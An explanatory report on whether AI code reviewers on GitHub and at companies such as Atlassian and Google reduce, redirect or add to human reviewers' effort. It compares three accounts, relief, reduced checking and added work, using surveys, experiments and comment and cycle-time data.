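# Human reviewer effort when AI reviewers also comment on pull requests

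## How AI reviewers join a code review, and how human effort is measured

In code review, a colleague checks a change to a program before it enters the shared codebase. On GitHub, the author proposes the change in a pull request, which shows the rest of the team the lines the author wants to add, remove or rewrite. Since 2023, many teams have added an AI reviewer, a tool that uses a language model to comment on the pull request, often before any person has looked at it.

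Researchers disagree about whether the colleague then does less work, more work or just different work. Part of the disagreement is factual, but a good part comes from differences in what they count as work and which pull requests they compare.

### The course of a pull request

The author opens the pull request and names one or more reviewers, or lets the platform suggest them. If the team has set an AI reviewer to run automatically, its comments usually come first. According to *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026), they arrive within seconds or minutes, whereas a human reviewer gets to the change when other work permits. The AI reviewer comments on particular lines, and can summarise the change and suggest revisions. GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot code review, makes no comment in 29% of its reviews and averages about 5.1 comments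 per review, according to the company's March 2026 post *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

The author can now fix what the tool flagged, dispute it, or leave it for the human reviewer. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let whoever closes a Copilot comment record the reason as addressed, won't fix, or incorrect. If the author fixes the code before the human review, the reviewer sees a different change from the one first submitted, which complicates any later count of what the reviewer found.

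Then a person reads the change, comments, and either approves it or asks for more work. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works at Google. Each comment is attached to a range of lines in one snapshot of a file. The author of the change edits a local copy and uploads a new snapshot, and this repeats until the author and all reviewers are satisfied and no automated check blocks the merge. Google's AI reviewer runs again on every snapshot, so its comments can arrive before the first human reading or between later ones. Teams differ in whose approval they require. In the open-source projects that Xu and colleagues studied, a human maintainer (someone responsible for the project) makes the final decision to merge or reject.

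### What teams want from review

Teams review code for several reasons besides finding defects. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists improving the code, passing on knowledge, keeping track of teammates' work, and sharing ownership of the codebase. One developer interviewed for the paper, who worked at a large software company, called review the main way of keeping up with what was happening in the product and was therefore reluctant to let a personal review agent run unattended. At Google, experienced reviewers use their comments to teach newcomers a programming language's conventions.

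Code review also affects who is accountable for a change. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, list governance and bringing new members into a project among review's established functions. Responsibility is harder to assign when AI is involved. The engineering publication LeadDev asked survey respondents who is accountable when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it; 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). An AI reviewer could therefore catch every bug a human reviewer would have caught and still not do all of the human's review work.

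### From fixed rules to agents

Code review began as formal inspection, with meetings and assigned roles. A lighter process replaced it, in which people can comment at different times and from different places, and automated tools can take part too. The early tools were rule-based bots, accounts that apply fixed checks without a language model. *Suggestion Bot* (Palvannan and Brown, 2023) describes several: Review Bot, which the software company VMware used to gather the output of programs that check code without running it; Dependabot, which flags outdated packages; and Codecov, which reports how much of the code the tests exercise. Such bots changed how much maintainers and contributors wrote to each other before language models arrived.

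Fixed rules work badly where a guideline has exceptions or calls for judgement, such as whether a code comment is clear. Google built AutoCommenter to check code against such guidelines. Its developers trained a language model on about 800,000 examples from past reviews in which a human reviewer had linked to a page of coding guidance. Given a single source file, the model returned the location of a likely violation and a link to the relevant rule. It did not assess whether a change was a good idea. About 3,000 volunteers had access to the tool from July 2022, about half of Google's developers from July 2023, and all of them from October 2023.

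General-purpose reviewers followed. *A swarm of AI bots descends on code reviews* (2025), a page from the analytics vendor Software.com, dates the private preview of Copilot code review to 29 October 2024 and its general release to 4 April 2025, and lists CodeRabbit, Sourcery AI and Korbit AI among its rivals. The public preview began on 26 February 2025. Xu and colleagues use that date as the start of a natural experiment because the preview made an AI reviewer available to many projects at about the same time.

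By March 2026 GitHub had rebuilt Copilot code review as an agent, a system that chooses its own steps. It explores the rest of the repository, reads linked discussions and keeps notes from earlier reviews. It could not review pull requests above 300 files or 20,000 lines until GitHub removed the limit in August 2026. These dates affect how to interpret the evidence, because a result from 2023 may concern a tool that processed one file at a time.

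### How common AI review is at the end of 2026

No single figure covers the whole industry. The most recent comes from the LeadDev survey, which Kerner reported on 24 November 2026. Of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those same agents wrote. The question leaves out teams that use AI only to review code written by people. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review, sponsored the survey.

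Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a company that encourages AI use in July and August 2026. Of these, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. The response rate was 9%, so developers with strong views may be overrepresented.

The share of reviews or pull requests that involve AI is lower than the share of people who use it. GitHub reported in March that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the platform, and that over 12,000 organisations run it on every pull request. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines 207 GitHub projects that had all adopted some form of AI review. Reviewers built on language models took part in 8% of pull requests on average in the earlier period, and AI agents took part in 36% in the later one.

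Changes reviewed by AI are often written by AI too, but the two categories are distinct. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) relays GitHub's figures, which show that 17% of pull requests began with an agent's draft in March 2026 and over 40% did in September. A reviewer whose habits changed during 2026 was therefore probably facing both new comments from AI and new code from AI, so a study has to separate the effects of the two.

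### Three outcomes, and what each leaves out

Reviewer effort means the time people spend checking a change, the code they inspect, the problems they look for, and the comments they write. Platforms record only the comments well, so researchers rely on three outcomes as proxies for effort or its results.

The easiest measure to collect is the number of comments that humans write. It captures visible discussion, including questions and teaching. But it doesn't distinguish a reviewer who reads every line carefully and finds nothing wrong from one who never opens the file. Even a reviewer who finds problems may not write them all down. Vijayvergiya and colleagues encountered this problem when they tried to score their model against human comments, because a reviewer may mention a recurring fault once and expect the author to fix it everywhere, may not know every rule, or may choose to look only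 at the changed lines.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that machine comments inflate apparent review effort when researchers don't separate them from human ones. Filtering out bot accounts only partly solves this, because some AI-generated comments may well appear under a human name. Among the AI users whom Newman and colleagues asked, 46% generate review comments with AI and post a selection, and 23% have AI-generated comments posted automatically without editing.

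Studies also define a comment differently. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), a study of 33,228 pull requests from two AI infrastructure projects, counts messages in the general discussion thread but not comments attached to lines of code, where much of the detailed reviewing happens. It also counts messages from bots, and attributes 15–20% of the increase it observed to them.

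The second outcome is time. Some studies measure the time to approval, while others use cycle time, which runs from the opening of the pull request to the merge. GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) introduced an official version of cycle time, the median number of minutes from creation to merge for pull requests that Copilot reviewed. Teams care about cycle time because it shows how long finished work waits before anyone can use it. But it is a poor measure of effort because it includes nights, automated tests and the time the author spends making corrections. In the small user study by Palvannan and Brown, participants needed a little over seven minutes on average to inspect a modest pull request by hand, yet they described an ideal turnaround as anything from the same day to a week. An AI reviewer could therefore cut the wait from two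 days to one without changing how long the human reviewer spends on the review.

The third outcome, missed defects, is closest to what most people want to know. These are faults in the change that neither the AI reviewer nor the human reported before merging. They are hard to count because somebody has to discover them later. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the intended problem but contained a fault affecting how nearly everyone views their mail, which the team realised only after merging the code. Other faults stay dormant for years, or cause trouble that nobody traces back to a particular pull request. In the LeadDev survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, and 24% said theirs tracks no review metrics at all.

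A common substitute is the share of flagged problems that authors fix before merging, which GitHub monitors for Copilot. This share helps in judging whether the comments are useful, but it doesn't account for faults that nobody flagged. Raw counts of later bugs are also flawed, because a team that takes on riskier changes will miss more defects even if its reviewers are as careful as before.

### How studies try to isolate the effect

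The simplest design is the before-and-after comparison, which measures an outcome before and after a project adopts an AI reviewer. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* uses this design, with each project's period before language models as the baseline. The result also includes the effects of everything else that changed in the meantime. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) shows how large that background change can be. In open-source AI research repositories, comments on pull requests with traces of AI use had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of their early-2024 rate, and comments on those without such traces had fallen to 46%. The share of pull requests without AI traces that received a formal human review stayed near 80%. "AI use" in this study means using AI to write code, so the figures do not measure the effect of AI reviewers. But a team that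 adopted an AI reviewer in 2025 and then saw its comments halve could easily credit the tool with a decline that was happening anyway.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by adding a comparison group. Suppose reviewers who adopt the tool go from ten comments a week to seven, while reviewers who do not adopt it go from ten to eight. The estimated effect is the first change minus the second:

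(7 − 10) − (8 − 10) = −1

The estimated effect of the tool is therefore a loss of one comment rather than three. Xu and colleagues apply the method month by month, from March 2024 to February 2026, to 689 maintainers who had Copilot review at least one of their pull requests and 1,902 who did not. Because maintainers adopted Copilot at different times, the analysis compares those who have started using it with those who have not yet started.

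The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in parallel without the tool, which no one can check directly. The assumption fails if maintainers turn to AI because pull requests are piling up. This is a realistic worry, since Newman and colleagues' interviews suggest that growing volume may drive people to use AI for review. Differences between the groups that exist before the AI reviewer has acted on anything are called selection effects.

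Survival analysis is a way of handling time. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live, and here the event is a merge. Its advantage is that it keeps pull requests that are still unmerged when the data end. Xu and colleagues' sample has 643,272 pull requests, of which 500,419 merged; dropping the other 143,000 or so would have removed many of the slowest cases. The model estimates a hazard, the rate at which pull requests still open at a given moment get merged:

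h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline rate at time t, x is the feature of interest (for instance, 1 if an AI reviewed the change and 0 if not), and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. A ratio above 1 means faster merging, and a ratio below 1 means slower merging. In the same data, among pull requests that Copilot did not review, those with roughly 2.7 times as many added lines have a hazard ratio of 0.904, so at any given moment the larger change is 9.6% less likely to merge. This does not mean that the wait is 9.6% longer, and the ratio does not measure how closely anyone read the code.

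Even a careful model of public data depends on who counts as an independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had assigned the task to the agent. Agent-authored changes get independent review more often than human-authored ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less often if the developer counts as the author.

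In a controlled experiment, researchers decide who sees the AI comments, ideally at random, which removes selection effects. Companies can run such experiments at scale. Google did so in 2023 when it rolled out AutoCommenter to about half its developers, although confidentiality kept its researchers from publishing absolute numbers or the distribution of review times. Laboratory experiments can also use injected defects, which are faults that researchers plant in the code so that they know exactly what there is to find. These experiments are less realistic, since participants usually review unfamiliar code and will never have to maintain it.

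Flaws in an experiment's design can also distort its results. Palvannan and Brown had a handful of participants review a pull request by hand and then review the same code with a rule-based bot, so everyone already knew the change in the second round. Their headline result compares the seven minutes people spent reading with the roughly 50 seconds the bot took to run, but the bot's running time does not measure human time.

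## Three accounts of what an AI reviewer does to human effort

Some people expect a human reviewer's job to be easier when an AI reviewer has already commented on a pull request, because the routine faults are gone and only the design is left to discuss (the relief account). Others expect the reviewer to look less carefully, because the change seems to have been checked already (the reduced-checking account). Still others point out that the reviewer now has to judge the AI's comments as well as the code, and will have more pull requests to review (the added-work account).

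Each account has supporters among people who review code for a living, and two large studies from 2026 record their reasons. Newman and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and based their survey on the interviews. Each respondent answered questions about either the difficulties of reviewing or using AI to review, so figures on the two topics come from different people.

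Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog articles and Reddit threads by practitioners, drew a sample of 3,100 from the relevant ones written in 2025 and 2026, and had a language model label the arguments in them. They then used the labels to build, largely by hand, a map of 26 factors joined by 67 causal links. They marked three links as contested because practitioners disagree about the direction of the effect. The map records what people argue, which may differ from what happens in their teams. Some of the writers sell review tools, and a language model may have written some of the texts.

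### Relief: the AI clears routine faults

Companies that make AI reviewers describe a division of labour between the AI and people. GitHub's 2025 post *Code review in the age of AI* assigns the AI what it calls the "grind" layer of a review: typos, unused arguments, inconsistent variable names, and code that resembles a known security hole. People remain responsible for architecture, mentoring, and deciding whether a feature should exist. Atlassian divides the work in nearly the same way. Its AI reviewer, Rovo Dev, which it runs on more than 1,900 repositories, handles the repetitive parts of a review that need little context, while its engineers handle logic, architecture and design.

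It matters to this argument that the AI reviewer runs first, sometimes on the author's own machine before the pull request exists. The author deletes leftover imports and adds missing tests before a colleague opens the change, so the colleague doesn't have to spot those faults, write about them, or wait for a corrected version. GitHub's Copilot team interviewed developers who worked this way and concluded that these developers had cut the back-and-forth by roughly a third. That figure is closer to an impression than a measurement, but it fits what Newman and colleagues heard from their respondents, who said the most helpful change a team could make was to have the author or an AI tool review the code before any colleague does.

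In the last step, the reviewer spends the saved attention on harder questions. Agarwal and colleagues treat AI assistance as a boost to the reviewer's skill that lets the same person find either more problems in the same time or as many in less time. A reviewer who uses the saved time for other work still gains something. But the promised improvement in design review depends on reviewers spending that time on it, and nothing in the tool makes them do so.

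The argument also depends on the quality of the AI's comments, because a reviewer who has to sort good comments from bad has swapped one routine task for another. Atlassian tries to filter out the bad comments in advance. A second language model discards comments that don't match the code, and then a classifier trained on more than 50,000 earlier comments discards those unlikely to lead to a change.

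If AI reviewers relieve humans of work, a fall in human comments is good news. Atlassian presents its 35.6% fall in human-written comments as a lighter workload, and also reports a 30.8% fall in median cycle time. According to DX's company newsletter *what are code reviews even for*, many developers would like AI to take on high-volume routine work and flag risky changes, but not to merge code or take final responsibility.

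The survey by Newman and colleagues is the best evidence that reviewers' attention has moved. Of 322 respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted authoring, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. In the other set of questions, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. Sixty-eight percent said they had become faster, and 11% said they had become slower.

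Two things weaken these favourable numbers as evidence for relief. First, the 71% describes a change since colleagues began writing code with AI, and Newman and colleagues attribute it only partly to AI reviewers clearing small faults. Larger and more numerous pull requests also force people to give up reading line by line. Second, 56% of the same group said they now spend more effort checking that a pull request addresses the right problem, and 44% said authors discuss design with them less in advance. Some of the "higher-level" work therefore used to happen before the review, or was unnecessary when authors knew exactly what they had written.

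The other weakness is that quality is self-reported. A reviewer who catches more faults with an AI's help will say that quality has improved, but so will one who catches fewer and feels reassured by a page of sensible comments. Only a count of defects can distinguish the two cases.

Even where AI reviewers relieve developers of line-by-line reading as promised, developers may understand the system less well, because reading individual lines is one of the ways they learn how it fits together. Agarwal and colleagues propose that reviewers who concentrate on intent and architecture build up comprehension debt, a growing gap between what the code does and what the team understands of it, even if they pay close attention. The survey supports this only in part. Half the respondents said review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, against 28% who disagreed, and 62% said their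 exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring. But respondents split almost evenly on whether review still helps them keep up their understanding of the codebase.

### Reduced checking: reviewers look less closely

The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) sums up the general worry as "oversight degrades the overseer". It concerns people who supervise AI agents of every kind and draws on decades of research into automation. People tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. They are also more likely to agree with a system's judgement if they see it before forming their own. In code review, the worry is about where reviewers look, how hard they look, and whether they feel responsible for the result.

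An AI reviewer attaches its comments to particular lines. A reviewer who works through them in order starts where the AI found something, and may feel finished when the last comment is settled. This is anchoring, and many reviewers do a version of it on purpose. Newman and colleagues found that 57% of their respondents use AI comments to understand a pull request or guide their attention. The habit is sensible if the comments are on the serious faults, but poor if the serious fault is in a file without comments. In the same study, 54% said that AI comments fail to catch all the important issues in at least half of cases.

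The most direct test of anchoring in code review predates AI reviewers, and its results don't support the worry. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, had 85 developers review a code change, but showed only some of them an existing comment about one bug. The researchers counted who found a second bug of the same type and who found a bug of a different type. They expected the comment to make developers more likely to find the bug of the same type and less likely to find the other.

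For three of the four bugs, the comment made no detectable difference. The exception involved a check that reviewers normally forget, whether a value passed into a function might be empty. Here the comment worked as a reminder. Developers who had seen it were much more likely to find another instance of the problem, and they were no worse at finding other bugs. But participants saw only one comment, which they took to come from another reviewer. That is a weak stimulus compared with a tool that has visibly gone over the whole change, so the experiment is better evidence of how a single comment directs attention than of how reviewers behave when they feel reassured that the code has already been checked.

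The closest evidence for that comes from factory inspection. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, had 42 students search images of circuit boards for scratches, cracks and soldering faults. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which they believed a robot had already marked the defects. The marks included every defect in the first 240 images but left out five in the last 80. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3.

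Both groups uncovered almost the entire surface of the boards and took their time doing so. The researchers suspect that people in the second group kept moving the cursor but paid less attention to what it revealed. If code reviewers do the same, the drop in attention won't show up in how long they spend or which files they open.

A prior check doesn't always do harm, however. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) had pairs of people search images in a task modelled on mammogram reading, where the second person could see the first person's marks. The second inspectors searched for significantly less time, but they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs together still found more than people working alone. Cymek also describes an earlier experiment on checking documents, in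 which the second checker spent less time and missed more errors if the first was highly reliable, but not if the first was less reliable. Human reviewers may likewise relax most when the AI reviewer is good.

Whether relaxing lets more defects through depends on how much the human relaxes and how much the AI catches. If the AI reviewer finds a share *a* of the defects, and the human then finds a share *h* of those that remain, the share that both miss is

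missed = (1 − a) × (1 − h)

Suppose a reviewer working alone would find 70% of the defects, and an AI reviewer finds half. If the human stays just as careful, the two together miss 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If the human relaxes and finds only 50% of what the AI leaves, they miss 25%, which is still better than the 30% the human would miss alone. The pair does worse than the human alone only if the human finds less than 40% of what the AI leaves. These figures assume that the defects the AI misses are no harder for a person to find than the others, which is probably optimistic, since the AI finds the easy ones.

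Evidence that human reviewers check less closely when an AI has reviewed first doesn't establish that more defects reach the shared codebase as a result.

The remaining part of the argument is about responsibility, and evidence from reviews that involve only people supports it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports an experiment at Meta, where authors may ask a whole team for a review instead of naming a person. Each member can then assume that someone else will do it. When Meta randomly assigned the change to one of the three most suitable reviewers, the time in review fell by 11.6%. The time reviewers spent on each review didn't change significantly. Shared responsibility had delayed the start of reviews, but the experiment provides no evidence that it had made them more superficial.

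Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) examined how responsibility feels to the people involved in *Accountability in Code Review*. After 16 interviews, they ran focus groups with 23 software engineers. Participants spent the first hour reviewing code together and the second discussing ChatGPT's reviews of code they had brought. The researchers found that people feel individually answerable for code while they write it, out of personal standards, integrity, pride and concern for their reputation. Once colleagues review the code, the responsibility becomes joint, and one participant said that after approving a change, "I'm also on the line".

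ChatGPT couldn't take on that share of the responsibility, because nobody can hold a language model to account in return and its approval does nothing for an engineer's reputation. Participants also missed the human exchange and didn't trust the model's judgement. One said that with a language model as reviewer, "I'll be the only person responsible". Another expected less accountability overall.

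Supporters of the reduced-checking account argue that a review by two people works partly because each feels answerable to the other. If an AI does much of the visible reviewing, they reason, the human approval becomes a formality, and the person giving it no longer feels that a missed bug would be their own failure. Practitioners in the sample that Agarwal and colleagues analysed also connect attention with ownership, and one remarked that "nobody owns" logic that no human has reviewed in depth. GitHub says that whoever presses the merge button remains accountable, which establishes whom to blame but doesn't guarantee that the person feels responsible while reading.

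The accountability study supports the first steps of this reasoning better than its conclusion. In the second hour of the focus groups, ChatGPT replaced the colleagues as reviewer, whereas most teams add an AI reviewer to a human one. Someone who distrusts the AI and feels solely responsible also has good reason to read more closely. Several participants were glad to use ChatGPT as a first filter before their colleagues looked, which is the recommendation in the relief account. The distrust also dates from early 2024. One complaint was that ChatGPT couldn't see the rest of the codebase, but the agent version of Copilot code review can.

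Reviewers may also relax gradually. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which people who must approve one request after another stop reading them. They argue that skills fade too, so the person who must step in when the system fails is out of practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) finds a similar pattern among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line commenting fell by 22%. In the same repositories, approval of human-written changes fell.

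These reviewers were judging AI-written code, so the study can't show how AI comments affect them. Agarwal and colleagues found an apparently opposite trend on GitHub. In mid-2025, over half of the merged agent-written pull requests in their sample had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the roughly 14% that is normal for human-written ones. Both findings can be true if more changes get reviewed but each experienced reviewer looks less closely.

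Supporters of this account are likely to cite the survey by Newman and colleagues, in which 47% of respondents said they fail to review as thoroughly as they want more often since colleagues began writing code with AI, and 19% said less often. But the question wasn't about AI reviewers. The surrounding answers suggest other causes, which would lead reviewers to cut corners with or without AI comments. Of the respondents, 60% more often face pull requests that are too large, against 13% less often, and 42% more often feel pressure to review faster.

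In response to a more relevant question from the other half of the survey, 46% said that after relying on AI, they worry at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. This doesn't show that their reviews were insufficient, and worried reviewers may well reread the code.

### Added work: comments to verify and more changes to review

Someone has to check whether an AI comment about the code is true. The reviewer reads the comment, finds the lines it refers to, works out what the code does, and decides whether the problem is real and whether it matters. When Newman and colleagues asked developers how they respond to AI comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant, and only 4% said they mostly ignore them.

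If five comments take two minutes each to verify, the AI reviewer has to save the human reviewer more than ten minutes elsewhere to leave them better off. How often it does so depends on the comments. Of the respondents, 53% find them too long or complex at least half the time, 42% find them nitpicking that often, and 35% find them inaccurate that often. But only 28% say that AI feedback is hard or slow to verify at least half the time, so most developers can usually verify a comment with modest effort.

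False alarms can take a lot of effort, because refuting one requires knowledge. A practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues describes language models that confidently report a critical security hole in a database query whose form already prevents the attack. A developer told Newman and colleagues about comments that sound right but make no sense, which pull request authors follow anyway, introducing new problems. The human reviewer then has to catch a fault that the AI review caused.

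AI comments also create work for people who didn't ask for them. When pull request authors leave these comments unanswered, a human reviewer has to decide whether to pursue them, and 47% of respondents have followed up with authors about such comments. One interviewee declined to run an AI review on other people's changes, feeling that whoever starts the review must verify everything it produces.

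*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami, Cassee and colleagues, 2025) compared this mental effort with the effort that human feedback demands. The researchers gave 20 software engineers reviews of their own code from two or three peers and from ChatGPT. The AI review was emotionally easier to take because it was always polite and the engineers had no relationship with it to manage. But it took more mental effort to process because it was long and sometimes missed the context. The researchers then changed the model's instructions, and the 15 engineers who returned for a second round reported less effort when the feedback was short, clearly organised and practical. The participants were code authors, not reviewers, but both groups have to decide whether a comment is right. The burden of verification therefore seems to depend a good deal on how a team sets up its tool.

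The added-work account also holds that AI reviewers increase the number of pull requests. An author who can get feedback from an AI within minutes, without bothering a colleague, has less reason to hold back a rough or marginal change. More changes arrive, and each still needs a person's approval. A reviewer who handles eight pull requests a day at 25 minutes each spends 200 minutes on them. If AI help cuts each review to 20 minutes but twelve pull requests now arrive, the total rises to 240 minutes, which leaves the reviewer less time for other work.

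Developers complain about volume. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how they discuss AI-assisted development, describes a team with six reviewers that receives 30 pull requests a day. Other developers felt that they were the first person to look at the code, or that an author was using them to write the next prompt for an AI. Reviewers surveyed in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also reported more pressure from the volume of AI-authored pull requests. They said these pull requests change how they communicate, particularly when a submission lacks context or merely repeats a tool's output.

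These complaints are about code that an AI wrote. They can't confirm the separate claim that AI *review* brings in more submissions, because easy code generation would fill the queue even without AI reviewers.

Newman and colleagues' results show that AI review has not made the volume manageable. Of their respondents, 56% find it harder to keep up than before AI-assisted authoring, and 22% find it easier. None of the four measures they tested was associated with less difficulty keeping up: whether respondents had used AI for review, how often they did so, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests they were reviewing, and how often they saw them. Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty (effect size 0.16).

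This result counts against the relief account but doesn't refute it. It may reflect a selection effect, since people with long queues have more reason to try an AI reviewer. One interviewee built a review agent because reviews had threatened to fill the whole working day. The possible selection effect also means that the slight extra burden among users doesn't confirm the added-work account. Nor does the result contradict the 68% who say AI has made them faster, because they were judging the speed of their reviews, and each review can get faster while the queue grows.

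### Where the predictions overlap

A team could experience all three effects in one afternoon. Its reviewers may be glad that they no longer have to catch naming errors, skim the files the AI didn't comment on, and still finish late because there are four more pull requests than usual. Agarwal and colleagues argue that whether review gets better or worse depends on the expertise of the people involved and how the team organises the work, not on AI alone. The useful question is which effect dominates and under what conditions, and the answer depends heavily on the choice of measurement.

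Human reviewers may comment less because the AI has already caught the routine faults (relief) or because they are looking less closely (reduced checking). The content of the remaining comments can help distinguish the two. Relief should remove remarks about naming and formatting but leave those about design, which may even increase, whereas reduced checking should reduce both kinds. Added work should produce more comments, as reviewers reply to the AI and dispute its claims, although a reviewer with too many pull requests may write less on each.

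Review speed is just as ambiguous. Agarwal and colleagues separate review efficiency, the time a review takes, from review depth, the attention the reviewer gives to the change. A review may take less time because better tools sped it up without reducing depth, or because the reviewer skimmed. Only the added-work account gives a reason to expect slower reviews or longer queues, and even then a tired reviewer may approve quickly to clear the backlog.

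Researchers can distinguish relief from reduced checking most clearly by looking at the defects the AI missed and comparing how many of them human reviewers find with and without seeing the AI's comments. The total number of missed defects can mislead, because an AI reviewer that catches many faults can lower that total while the human becomes worse at finding the rest, as the circuit-board experiment and the arithmetic above both suggest. Overload can also cause people to miss defects, so a rise in missed defects across a busy team doesn't by itself show that the comments made anyone check less carefully.

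| Outcome | Relief | Reduced checking | Added work | Where two accounts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human comments per pull request | Fewer, mostly because routine remarks disappear | Fewer of every kind | As many or more, including replies to the AI | Relief and reduced checking: fewer comments |
| Speed | Faster, with the same attention to the code | Faster, with less attention to the code | Slower reviews or longer queues | Relief and reduced checking: faster approval |
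| Missed defects | Fewer, as people find more of the difficult ones | More of those the AI overlooked; the total can rise or fall | Little change, or more if reviewers are overloaded | Reduced checking and added work: people can miss more |

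## Whether human reviewers write fewer comments

Human reviewers should write fewer comments if an AI reviewer relieves them of work or leads them to check less, and as many as before or more if it adds to their work. Company data include examples of human comments falling, rising and staying the same. The best-known fall, at Atlassian, is hard to attribute to the AI making comments that people used to make, because the AI and human reviewers seldom comment on the same things.

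### The precedent of rule-based bots

*Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) examined how rule-based bots change discussion in 1,194 open-source GitHub projects. The study covered the year before and the year after each project adopted Codecov or a similar bot that reports test coverage. For each month, the researchers took the median number of comments on a pull request, excluding bot comments. They then fitted separate trends to the months before and after adoption to see whether the number of comments jumped at adoption and whether the trend changed direction. The model also controlled for the number of pull requests, authors and commits in each project.

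Projects merged more pull requests and rejected fewer after adopting a bot. On merged pull requests, human comments rose by about 2% at adoption and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. Wessel and colleagues summarize this as less communication, but the decline, though statistically significant, is small and had only just cancelled the initial rise after twelve months. On rejected pull requests, comments dropped by about 2.5% at adoption and the trend didn't change afterwards. The time to merge rose by more than a quarter at adoption and then followed its earlier trend, while rejections gradually became faster.

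The researchers asked 12 open-source developers what might explain these results. Eight said the bots had changed what people talk about. One recalled a maintainer who always had to point out missing tests until the bot started doing it. Eight said maintainers asked fewer questions because the bots gave them more confidence, though one of the eight worried that people could come to trust the bots too much. Two said repetitive bot messages disrupted the conversation.

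These developers were guessing at the causes of a result they had just heard, but together they gave both the relief account and the reduced-checking account, several years before AI reviewers became common. Coverage bots are only partly comparable to AI reviewers, because a coverage bot posts a measurement that nobody needs to verify, while an AI reviewer posts opinions about the code that may be wrong.

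### Atlassian's comparison

Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, report a much larger change at Atlassian, where all of them work. The version of Rovo Dev they studied used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to draft its comments. They looked at repositories that had the tool between January and July 2025, excluding those with more than 50 merged pull requests or more than 25 authors a week. Within these repositories, they compared pull requests that Rovo Dev had commented on with those it had not.

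| | With AI comments | Without AI comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 | |
| Human comments per pull request (mean) | 2.87 | 4.45 | −35.6% |
| Cycle time, first quartile | 1.06 hours | 2.40 hours | −56% |
| Cycle time, median | 14.35 hours | 20.73 hours | −31% |
| Cycle time, third quartile | 47.67 hours | 73.25 hours | −35% |

The paper describes the fall in comments as being "at the median value", but the figures are means, so a minority of pull requests with very long discussions could account for much of the gap.

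Because the two groups might differ in other ways, the researchers also tracked the average number of human comments per pull request for 77 weeks, 52 before Atlassian turned the tool on widely and 24 after. The average was significantly lower in the later period (p = 0.013, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13 times in 1,000). Median cycle time also fell significantly.

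On its own site, Atlassian reports a larger speedup, a 45% cut in cycle time since early 2025, from a median that had gradually risen to over three days. That starting point is far above the roughly 21 hours in the paper's group without AI comments, so the two figures must describe different sets of pull requests. The company also says that engineers used to wait an average of 18 hours for the first review comment, and that the wait is now zero. Rovo Dev comments immediately, so this figure doesn't measure how soon a person looks at the pull request. Among customers who tried a test version, average cycle time fell 32%, from 4.18 to 2.85 days.

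### Selection and background trends

Rovo Dev starts a review whenever someone opens a pull request, and its filters then discard the weaker comments. It may therefore have reviewed some of the pull requests without AI comments, with no comments left after filtering. If so, the comparison is between changes that gave the AI something to comment on and changes that didn't. These could easily receive different numbers of human comments for reasons unrelated to the tool.

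Suppose that routine pull requests get one human comment on average, that difficult ones get ten, and that the AI has no effect on either. If 21% of the pull requests with AI comments are difficult, they average

0.79 × 1 + 0.21 × 10 = 2.89

human comments. If 38% of the others are difficult, they average

0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 10 = 4.42.

This difference in mix reproduces almost all of Atlassian's gap even if nobody changes how they review. The difference is large, but not implausible for two groups that weren't randomly assigned.

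Selection could also make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. Large changes give the AI more to comment on and tend to provoke more human discussion. If they are overrepresented among the pull requests with AI comments, the true effect is bigger than 35.6%. The published comparison doesn't adjust for the size of the change, its author or the kind of work, so it's impossible to tell which bias is larger. Engineers at Atlassian complained that Rovo Dev lacked an overall understanding of the code, which gives some support to the idea that its comments survived more often on self-contained changes, which people would have approved with little discussion anyway.

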